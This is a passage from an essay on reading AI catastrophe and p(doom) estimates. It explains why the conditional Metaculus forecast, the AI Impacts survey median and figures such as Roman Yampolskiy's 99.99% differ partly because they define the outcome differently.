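The same mistake is easy to make with the real figures. The 28% community forecast on Metaculus isn't necessarily more pessimistic than the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey, because the 28% applies only if a global catastrophe happens. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 20%, the forecast would imply a 5.6% chance of one caused by an AI failure, and most of those catastrophes might leave billions of people alive. On these numbers, the forecasters could easily be less worried about extinction than the researchers.

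Lists of p(doom) figures have the same problem. Axios lists AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% alongside much lower ones from others. No difference in definitions could explain a gap that large, so he must expect a different future. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who otherwise gave probabilities similar to the worried group's, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone who agreed and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 20% would put extinction at 4%, and could give either number as their p(doom).
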